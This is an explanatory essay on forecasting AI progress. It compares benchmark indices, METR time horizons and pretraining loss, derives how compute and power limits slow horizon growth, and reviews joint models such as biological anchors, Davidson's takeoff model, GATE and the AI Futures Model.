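A benchmark score can't rise above 100 percent. Suppose the best model scores 50 percent and its successors gain one unit of capability a year. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, with a steepness of 1, they will score 73, 88 and 95 percent over the next three years. A straight line through the first two scores would predict 96 percent in the second year and 119 percent in the third. Someone who saw the scores flatten might decide that progress had slowed, although capability grew by the same amount every year.

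The ECI avoids the ceiling. On the original scale of the method behind it, Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Such units mean little to most readers, so they also fitted a conversion to METR's time horizon:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The fit is fairly good, with an R² of 0.85, but because the formula is exponential, an error of 0.1 capability units changes the horizon by about 45 percent. Ho and colleagues projected a capability of 4.4 units for October 2028, which the formula converts to about 1,900 hours, nearly a working year. They report it as 17 weeks, which is close to that figure only if a week is counted as 168 hours. Forecasts in weeks or months should therefore give the hours too.

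Time horizons have no ceiling either, and they are easier to interpret. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2 could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds and GPT-5 could do tasks of about three hours, a 5,400-fold increase. Their weakness is that METR's tasks need clear criteria for success. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI systems can do only much shorter tasks in real research. He finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. Four months is a short period, and staff may hand over messier work as models improve, but the objection is a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-month horizon can replace an employee for a month.

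Developers also track pretraining loss, the model's average error when it predicts unseen text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the loss falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a forecast of loss would have missed most of the gains from reasoning models.

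### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule: if compute grows half as fast, time horizons grow half as fast. They begin by assuming that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the 50% time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. In terms of growth rates, this becomes

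growth of Y = η × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here η is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. The growth rates are logarithmic, so a quantity that quadruples each year has twice the growth rate of one that doubles.

The next step is to explain where algorithmic progress comes from. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

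dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, and λ determines how much extra progress more experiments bring. A positive β usually means that each further percentage gain gets harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If algorithms improve too quickly, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, progress speeds up. It settles at the rate where both terms grow equally fast:

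growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Finally, they assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research and development (R&D) compute, R. Both then grow at the same rate as R, so

growth of Y = η × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R

Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Given the other assumptions, η must have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, a forecaster can use

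future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate η at 0.454 and take 0.95 for λ ÷ β from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Ten times as many experiments eventually lead to algorithms that lengthen it by a further factor of 2.7. Together they give a factor of 7.7, so the horizon grows almost in proportion to R&D compute. The two quantities also form nearly parallel lines on a logarithmic chart of OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025.

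The claim that compute caused the growth in horizons depends on the assumptions. The parallel lines don't show it, because anything else that grew steadily over those years, such as the number of researchers, would fit just as well.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues could test one of these assumptions, that η is constant. They needed models that differed in training compute but not in algorithms, and chose the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They ran METR's tasks directly on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores.

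They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation left after allowing for those levels. But the largest models had somewhat shorter horizons than the fit predicted.

One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model got too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore calculated the loss each model should have reached and replaced its compute with the least compute needed to reach that loss. This raised the R² to 0.949. A curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972.

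The relation holds reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families, neither of which consists of reasoning models. The test also provides no evidence on whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which is the more doubtful assumption.

### Delays under OpenAI's spending plan

To forecast horizons, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

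AI systems then reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins.

Diminishing returns make the delays longer. With the curved fit, the one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability comes seven years late instead of two. The two fits look similar on the Llama and Qwen data, but the small difference between them matters much more when the forecast goes beyond the range of that data.

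All these delays are relative to a trend in which horizons double every seven months. If horizons grow faster than that before 2028, systems will pass more of the milestones before the slowdown starts.

### From two working days to a working month

Suppose the best agent has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. To reach one working month (167 hours), the horizon has to grow by a factor of 10.4, which takes log₂ 10.4 = 3.4 doublings. If it doubles every four months, that takes about 14 months. If compute growth halves immediately, each doubling takes eight months and the total is 27 months.

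Halving the growth of compute means halving its logarithmic rate, so fourfold annual growth becomes twofold and ninefold becomes threefold.

| Target and initial doubling time | Compute growth continues | Halves at once | Halves after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours, 4 months | 14 months | 27 months | 15 months |
| 167 hours, 7 months | 24 months | 47 months | 35 months |
| 2,000 hours, 4 months | 28 months | 56 months | 44 months |
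| 2,000 hours, 7 months | 49 months | 98 months | 86 months |

With a four-month doubling time, a slowdown that begins after a year delays a horizon of one working month by only six weeks, because the agent has nearly reached it when the slowdown begins. The same slowdown delays a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) by 16 months. An error in the starting point matters less, since a true horizon of 8 or 32 hours would shift every date by only the time one doubling takes.

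The result is the date when an agent can do half of such tasks. The date when it can do them for less than a person would charge may be later.

### Whether compute explains the faster growth since 2024

METR's original analysis of data from 2019 to 2025 found that time horizons doubled every seven months, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on METR's 2026 update, horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with about threefold before.

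The ECI shows a similar change from April 2024, but such breaks are easy to find by mistake. When Ho and colleagues applied their detection method to artificial data with no acceleration, it detected one 38 percent of the time on average. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Epoch AI repeated its analysis with daily values to check for this, and still found an acceleration in horizons and the ECI.

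With Whitfill and colleagues' values, the model requires R&D compute to grow by a factor of 3.8 a year for horizons to double every seven months. That growth rate is plausible for the years before 2024. For horizons to double every four months, compute would have to grow by a factor of 10.5 a year. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of spending and of compute per dollar, compute is growing by a factor of about 4.5 a year at OpenAI and 6 at Anthropic. These rates are too low to explain the faster growth in horizons unless η has risen.

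One explanation for the speed-up in time horizon growth is that developers increased reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives this explanation and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending.

A single model can also skew a forecast. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the performance jump of Anthropic's Claude Mythos may reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the company can't repeat. If so, the jump would be compatible with Whitfill and colleagues' model, and growth should slow afterwards.

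### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on compute as a cause comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and held about 15 interviews. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

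METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Training compute may still have been important, but its growth rate hadn't risen enough to explain the change. Experimental compute, which Whitfill and colleagues treat as the source of algorithmic progress, could also have contributed. Anthropic's spending on training, research and its own use of its models rose about fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026, which would mean roughly seven times as much compute, though that includes work other than experiments.

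METR thinks most of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess as perhaps 80 percent. METR also says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

This conclusion contradicts Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that compute, rather than research labour, limits algorithmic progress. They made this assumption partly for simplicity, and it rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their model applies only until one begins.

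In another version of the model, algorithmic progress depends on both experimental compute and human researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slows horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small because staff numbers grow slowly. If AI systems can do research, the effective workforce could grow much faster, but the effect may still be limited. In the same formula, with compute growing fourfold a year, research labour would have to grow about 45-fold a year to double the long-run growth of horizons.

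According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that is right, and progress has only doubled, something other than labour must be holding research back. Compute for experiments is an obvious candidate. The employees may also have overestimated their productivity.

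Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The headline estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternatives, and 1.4 when the data include models from all developers. METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It says the estimate could be too high, partly because the index focuses on tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before the acceleration.

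The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers a different explanation, that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the two doublings do not combine into a fourfold speedup of the overall frontier.

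This seems a strong alternative explanation for Anthropic's scores, but it can't explain recent data on OpenAI's pretraining, which precedes reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one break to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. The faster rate is based on less than a year of data, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

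A forecaster can allow for the cause of the faster trend without settling what it is. A four-month doubling time means three doublings a year. Compute might account for the 1.7 doublings a year of the old trend, and something else for the remaining 1.3. In that case, if compute growth halves and the other source continues, horizons double 2.1 times a year, and the agent with a 16-hour horizon reaches a working month in 19 months. If the other source also disappears, it takes 47 months. The proportional rule gives 27 months, between the two, because it assumes that the other source depends on compute too.

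### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3x to 60x a year, in large part because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in training compute | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) | About 3 times | Compute to reach a given performance in pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
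| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times (1.9 to 37) | Gain needed to explain the growth of time horizons |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (1 to 50) | Gain needed to explain the growth of a combined benchmark score |
| Catching up | 16 to 60 times | Least compute used to match a score that an earlier model reached |

The lowest estimate leaves out post-training, including the methods that produced reasoning models. Whitfill and colleagues include it by working backwards from the horizon:

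growth of A = growth of Y ÷ η − growth of C

With a seven-month doubling time, horizons grow at a logarithmic rate of 1.19 a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, its logarithmic rate is 1.39. A then grows at 1.19 ÷ 0.454 − 1.39 = 1.23, or a factor of 3.4 a year, close to the paper's estimate of 3.5. The same calculation with a four-month doubling time gives a factor of 24 a year. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the doubling time, and it counts as algorithmic progress anything that training compute doesn't explain.

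Ho and colleagues use a similar method. Within a family of models trained the same way, they fit

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b the quality of the algorithms. The average k across three generations of Llama was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The answer depends mostly on k. Using only the first Llama generation gives 5, and using only Llama 3.1 gives about 20.

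Their conversion from capability to horizon makes the two studies comparable. Multiplying 3.69 by k gives η, which is 0.62 for the average k and 0.44 for Llama 3.1 alone. The second value almost matches Whitfill and colleagues' 0.454, which also relied partly on Llama 3.1. The studies therefore give similar estimates of how much compute helped that family, but they differ on whether it is typical and on how fast horizons have grown.

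To estimate how quickly later models catch up, one can take a score that some model has reached and track the least training compute that any later model needed to match it. By this measure, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median score level for models from 2023 to 2025, and by a factor of nearly 60 as a weighted average. Estimates for individual score levels range from about 2 to 30,000, and some are based on only two or three models.

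Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. Later developers know the target is possible and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. They may also tune their models to the benchmark. Reasoning models can match a score with less training by using more compute for each answer, so they cost less to train but more to run.

A forecast of the frontier depends on how much algorithms improve the largest runs, so a rate of 16 to 60 is too high, though it suits a forecast of how soon smaller developers will match today's best models. Forecasters also shouldn't combine η from one study with algorithmic progress from another. A lower η implies higher algorithmic progress, so mixing them can give a growth rate that neither data set supports.

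### Adding a limit on power

A power limit affects the forecast through compute. A company's yearly R&D compute is

R&D compute = power for R&D × FLOP per joule × seconds in a year

Each year's total compute grows in proportion to power multiplied by efficiency. Longer training runs let one model use more of that compute, but they don't increase the total.

Suppose that R&D compute has been growing fourfold a year, horizons double every four months, and energy efficiency improves by a factor of 1.42 a year. Keeping up that pace requires power to grow 2.8-fold. If a limit lowers its growth, the new doubling time under the proportional rule is

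new doubling time = old doubling time × ln(old compute growth) ÷ ln(new compute growth)

If power can grow only 1.5-fold a year, compute grows 1.5 × 1.42 = 2.13-fold, and the doubling time becomes 4 × 1.386 ÷ 0.756 = 7.3 months. The last column of the table uses the alternative in which 1.3 of the three doublings a year don't depend on compute growth.

| Power growth per year | Compute growth per year | Doubling time, proportional rule | 16 to 167 hours, proportional rule | 16 to 167 hours, partly independent of compute |
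|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 4 times | 4 months | 14 months | 14 months |
| 2 times | 2.8 times | 5.3 months | 18 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 7.3 months | 25 months | 18 months |
| None | 1.4 times | 15.8 months | 53 months | 24 months |

The cause of the recent speed-up changes the forecast by more than two years if power growth stops completely, but hardly affects it if power growth is moderately limited.

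The proportional rule probably overstates the initial effect of a sudden stop, because algorithmic progress adjusts gradually. Whitfill and colleagues expect the adjustment to remain fairly short while compute grows quickly, but compute doesn't grow quickly in the last row. If λ is 1, the fall in algorithmic progress takes about eight months to be half complete and more than three years to be nine-tenths complete.

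A limit on the level of power, unlike a limit on its growth, delays only the milestones that come after the limit is reached. If a company uses 1 gigawatt for R&D and can never get more than 5, its power can keep growing 2.8 times a year for about 19 months. By then, the horizon has grown from 16 to about 400 hours, well past a working month, so the limit doesn't delay that milestone. After that, power stays constant and each doubling of the horizon takes 15.8 months, so a 2,000-hour horizon arrives after 55 months instead of 28.

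The calculation needs the power available for R&D, which may grow more slowly than the company's total. If total power grows 1.5-fold a year while R&D's share falls from 60 to 40 percent over two years, R&D power grows only 1.2-fold a year. Compute for R&D then grows 1.7-fold a year, and the proportional rule gives a doubling time of about 10 months instead of 7.3.

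## Using models that project spending, compute and capability together

In the forecasts so far, money and electricity determine compute, and compute determines capability. A joint model also includes effects in the opposite direction. In a *money loop*, more capable AI earns more, developers spend part of the income on compute, and the compute makes AI more capable. In a *research loop*, AI does some of the work of improving AI, so algorithmic efficiency rises faster. With a money loop, spending in 2030 is an output of the model instead of an assumption, and a power shortage in 2027 also reduces spending in later years.

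### Biological anchors and Davidson's takeoff model

The oldest approach uses the human brain to estimate how much compute human-level AI needs. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that such AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040.

Ajeya Cotra's report on *biological anchors* (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the brain, and when a developer could afford it:

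date = first year in which affordable training compute × algorithmic efficiency reaches the requirement

Cotra's median forecast was 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The report doesn't model a feedback loop in which AI that is not yet transformative brings in revenue to pay for more chips or helps with research.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) keeps the brain-based requirement and adds a research loop. It divides hardware and software research into many tasks, and assumes that AI can do 20 percent of them at one level of effective compute and all of them at a higher level. Between those levels, AI does a growing share of the research, which makes effective compute rise faster.

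With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI (AI that can do almost everything) in 2040. Compute and algorithmic efficiency have since grown faster than those settings assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that newer data bring the date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Correcting these two growth rates therefore made the forecast about ten years earlier without any change to the model's feedback loop.

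### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* applies the money loop to the whole world economy. In words, its main equations are:

- compute stock next year = this year's stock − 30 percent for failures and obsolescence + new hardware
- effective compute = compute stock × software efficiency
- system capability = largest training run × a bonus for longer inference
- share of tasks AI can do = a straight line in the logarithm of system capability
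- digital workers on a task = inference compute assigned to it ÷ compute needed to replace one person
- world output = a combination of capital, human workers and digital workers

In this model, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital to benefit households as much as possible over time. The model therefore has no revenue, prices or competing companies. Research speeds up only because a richer economy spends more on it.

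With the default settings, AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start. The share begins to rise at about 4 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP, and each further tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points. AI can do all tasks at about 3 × 10³⁶ effective FLOP, a requirement Epoch AI took from Cotra's report.

Buying compute quickly costs extra, because chip factories take time to build:

cost ÷ normal price = ((2x + 1)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x

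Here x is the hardware added in a year as a multiple of the existing stock. Adding as much hardware as already exists costs ten times the normal price. This price increase is the closest thing the model has to a supply limit. With the default starting values, spending $200 billion a year adds about 1.3 times the existing stock, while spending $25 trillion adds only 5.4 times.

Energy also sets two upper limits, neither of which affects a forecast for the next few years. The first is on compute per dollar. Epoch AI assumed near-perfect chips and electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which would allow 100,000 times as much compute per dollar as today. This limit is based on the efficiency of 4-bit arithmetic, and using the 16-bit figure in the same passage would lower it about 17-fold. The second is on total compute, which the Earth's ability to shed heat limits to twenty billion times the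 amount available for running AI in 2025. Epoch AI left modelling the electricity supply to future work.

In the model's default run, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, and the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on the model, call that growth figure extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They tested three factors that could slow growth: developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who can't change tasks. The first two together cut initial investment from 24 to 15 percent of world output. With all three, growth still reaches 12 percent a year once AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

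According to the AI Futures Project, the model projects AGI in 2034 with median settings. Epoch AI stresses that the outputs depend on the chosen assumptions and aren't its own forecasts.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its forecast on METR's time horizon instead of the brain. Its model extends the trend in horizons until they are long enough for an *Automated Coder*, an AI that could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. Nobody knows how long that is, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, asks whether a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability would be enough or whether the horizon would have to reach 100 years.

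The research loop works as follows:

- effective compute = training compute × software efficiency
- coding ability and research taste = rising functions of effective compute
- research effort = a combination of coding work, compute for experiments, and research taste
- growth in software efficiency = research effort, with less effect as ideas get harder to find

*Research taste* is skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. AI takes over coding first, but faster coding helps less and less once experiments have to wait for compute. Better taste then matters more because it gets more out of each experiment.

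The forecasters set the growth of compute and staff as inputs, so higher revenue in the model doesn't buy more chips. Energy is only one of the reasons they give for expecting compute growth to slow.

Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, used settings that gave a median date of late 2030 for full automation of coding. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for model errors and data shortages. His 10th percentile is 2027 and his 90th is 2085.

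What happens after AI can do all the research depends heavily on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the one before. Ten doublings take 3.2 times as long as the first if each takes 0.7 times as long as the previous one, and 26 times as long if each takes 1.2 times as long. For research taste alone, the median estimate of this ratio is 1.2, but it is below 1 in 38 percent of the simulations.

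### AI in 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extends trends in both inputs and benchmark scores. Each year, training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5, AI companies' revenue by 3, the power for frontier AI by 2.1 and the installed capacity of AI chips by 2.3. If the input trends continue, the largest models in 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. If benchmark trends also continue, AI will be able to write complex scientific software from a plain description and answer open-ended questions about biology protocols.

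Epoch AI checks whether revenue could justify the investment, but a shortfall wouldn't reduce compute in the projection. It likewise treats energy as an output and compares it with supply. The totals aren't entirely consistent, since AI's share of world electricity in 2030 is 1.2 percent in one passage and 2 percent or more in another.

Trends projected separately can become inconsistent with each other. A frontier run used about 2.5 percent of installed capacity when Epoch AI wrote. After five years at the growth rates above, a frontier run would need between 40 and 120 percent, unless runs became longer. In a joint model, chips would become scarcer and more expensive well before then.

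| Model | Loop | Where energy enters | Kinds of AI | Training and use | Central result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | None | No separate role | One | Training only | Transformative AI in 2050 |
| Davidson | Research | Price, in the ceiling on hardware | One | Separate | AGI in 2040 |
| *GATE* | Money | Price, in the ceiling on hardware; heat limit | One | Separate | AGI in 2034 |
| AI Futures Project | Research | A possible cause of slower compute growth | One, with two skills | Experiments separate from training; no customer use | Full coding automation in late 2030 |
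| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | None | An output, compared with supply | General models and some scientific tools | Both, with similar totals over a model's life | 1,000 times the compute by 2030 |

The dates in the last column refer to different milestones, so they don't show which forecaster is more optimistic.

### One money loop in round numbers

Suppose a developer's best agent has a time horizon of 16 hours, and revenue rises $10 billion a year above plan. All of the following numbers are invented:

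1. The developer spends half of any extra revenue on compute, which comes to $5 billion a year.
2. Each extra $1 billion of compute lengthens the horizon by 0.8 hours, so it rises to 20 hours.
3. Each extra hour brings in another $1 billion a year, so revenue rises by a further $4 billion.

Each round is 0.4 times the size of the one before (0.5 × 0.8 × 1), so the increases shrink and extra revenue levels off at $10 billion ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about $16.7 billion.

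A developer with $5 billion can rent about 285,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. The chips need roughly 430 megawatts, at 1.5 kilowatts each. A round takes one year if the power is ready, but three if the developer has to wait two years for it.

| Years after the first rise | Extra revenue, no wait | Horizon, no wait | Extra revenue, two-year wait | Horizon, two-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
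| 0 | $10.0 billion | 16.0 hours | $10.0 billion | 16.0 hours |
| 1 | $14.0 billion | 20.0 hours | $10.0 billion | 16.0 hours |
| 3 | $16.2 billion | 22.2 hours | $14.0 billion | 20.0 hours |
| 6 | $16.6 billion | 22.6 hours | $15.6 billion | 21.6 hours |

In this weak loop, the wait delays the gains but doesn't change their eventual total. The wait matters much more in a strong loop. If each extra hour of horizon brought in $4 billion, every round would be 1.6 times the size of the last, so the increases would grow by 60 percent a year without the wait and 17 percent a year with it.

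A research loop is less sensitive to delays in power supply, because better algorithms also improve the output of chips already running. It still slows down if testing new ideas takes more compute.

### Objections and replies

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and the forecasters describe many of the values as intuitive guesses. With so many parameters, a modeller could justify a wide range of dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with eight. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for AI doing more than 99 percent of AI research is late 2032.

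Most of the extra detail therefore seems unnecessary for estimating a central date. The detailed model has other uses, such as testing what would happen if a developer stopped hiring or had less compute for experiments. The two models also rely on some of the same trends, so their similar dates only weakly confirm each other. The simpler model's results are still imprecise, with AI efficiency rising between 1,000-fold and 10-million-fold by 2035 in most of its simulations.

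Another complaint is that one or two assumptions produce the striking results. In *GATE*, AI can eventually do every task, and rapid growth largely follows from that. Potlogea and Ho reply that growth stays high when they add factors that slow it, and that critics call the model both too cautious and too aggressive. The first reply is only partly convincing. Full automation remains possible in the model even when investors doubt it, so the test shows how doubt delays automation but not what happens if the doubters are right. Criticism from both sides doesn't settle much either, because the model could make errors in both directions that don't cancel out.

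The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, is more concerned that it uses a single fixed number for how far human and AI work depend on each other. AI that now makes experienced staff more productive might later supervise or replace them. Golub doubts that the main predictions would hold under a more realistic treatment, but considers the model a valuable starting point for argument.

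The evidence on feedback is also weak. The AI Futures Project's previous model, used for its *AI 2027* scenario, projected a superhuman coder in January 2027, while its new model projects one in December 2031. About two years of this five-year difference come from the new model giving AI a smaller effect on research before that milestone. The old model left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. The forecasters say such corrections changed their views more than new evidence did.

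One argument for including the research loop is that leaving it out sets its strength to zero, which is also a guess. METR's investigation at Anthropic suggests that zero is too low, though its estimate is very uncertain. Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate from repeated measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers, but says the data don't exist. He trusts the model more to predict when AI research will be automated than to predict what happens afterward.

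### Finding the parameter that matters most

A forecaster can find the most important parameter by changing one at a time:

1. Run the model with the best guess for every parameter.
2. Give each parameter a low and a high value that seem about equally plausible.
3. Rerun the model with one parameter at its low value, then at its high value, and the rest unchanged.
4. Rank the parameters by how far they move the result.

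A stripped-down version of the brain-based method is enough to show this. Using base-10 logarithms,

years to full automation = (log requirement − inference bonus − log largest run) ÷ (log compute growth + log algorithmic growth)

The requirement, the inference bonus and the largest training run at the start of 2025 (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP) are defaults from *GATE*. The bonus is 2.5 powers of ten, because the model allows inference to rise 100,000-fold and counts 100 times more inference as equivalent to 10 times more training. If compute grows 4.2 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows by 1.10 powers of ten a year. The remaining gap of 8.3 powers of ten then closes in 8.3 ÷ 1.10 = 7.5 years, or by mid-2032.

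| Parameter | Low, best and high values | Years at low value | Years at high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement, in FLOP | 10³³, 3 × 10³⁶, 10⁴¹ | 4.4 | 11.6 | 7.3 |
| Compute growth per year | 2, 4.2, 5 times | 10.7 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Inference needed to replace 10 times more training | 10, 100, 10,000 times | 5.3 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| Algorithmic growth per year | 2, 3, 6 times | 9.0 | 5.9 | 3.1 |

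The requirement matters about twice as much as anything else, and it has the least evidence behind it. The full model's date of 2034 is less than two years from this one-line estimate. The extra economics changes the date much less than a different guess about the requirement would.

Forecasters need to test the assumed shape of a trend in the same way as the numbers. The AI Futures Project assumes that each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last. When Kokotajlo switched to steady doubling and changed nothing else, the forecast date for full coding automation moved back five years, to 2034. With steady doubling every four months, the forecast date was 2030.

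Changing one parameter at a time can miss the effects of parameters in combination. In the worked loop, the two-year wait looks harmless unless the loop is also strong. The forecaster should vary the top few parameters together, or draw all of them at random many times.

Some surprising results are only calculation errors, so Epoch AI recommends changing the settings slightly to see whether an odd result persists. Recording the values used also helps, because the technical paper gives the default ceiling on software efficiency as 10⁴ in one place and 10⁵ in another.

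### When to use a simple extrapolation

A simple extrapolation is usually better when the forecast covers less than one or two rounds of the loop, because feedback has little time to act. It is also better when the past trend already includes the feedback. If AI has been speeding up research since 2024, the trend in time horizons since then already includes some of that speedup, so adding a research loop would count it twice.

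As a rule of thumb, the AI Futures Project suggests extending a trend for about as long as it has already lasted. For time horizons, that allows roughly seven years at the average rate since 2019, but less than three at the faster rate since 2024.

Extrapolations need to be checked against physical and economic limits. The AI Futures Project points out that $20 billion of AI revenue growing 4.1-fold each year would reach $100 trillion, nearly the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. At the threefold annual growth rate in *AI in 2030*, revenue would reach that level less than two years later. Neither calculation accounts for the demand or the physical resources that this much revenue would require.

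A joint model is worth using when someone wants to know the effect of changing an input, for example by capping power or taxing chips, or when the forecast extends to a time when AI could do most AI research. It helps to run the extrapolation first and then add one feedback loop at a time. If the two forecasts differ only because of a parameter that nobody has measured, the extrapolation should be the main forecast and the joint model's result an alternative scenario.
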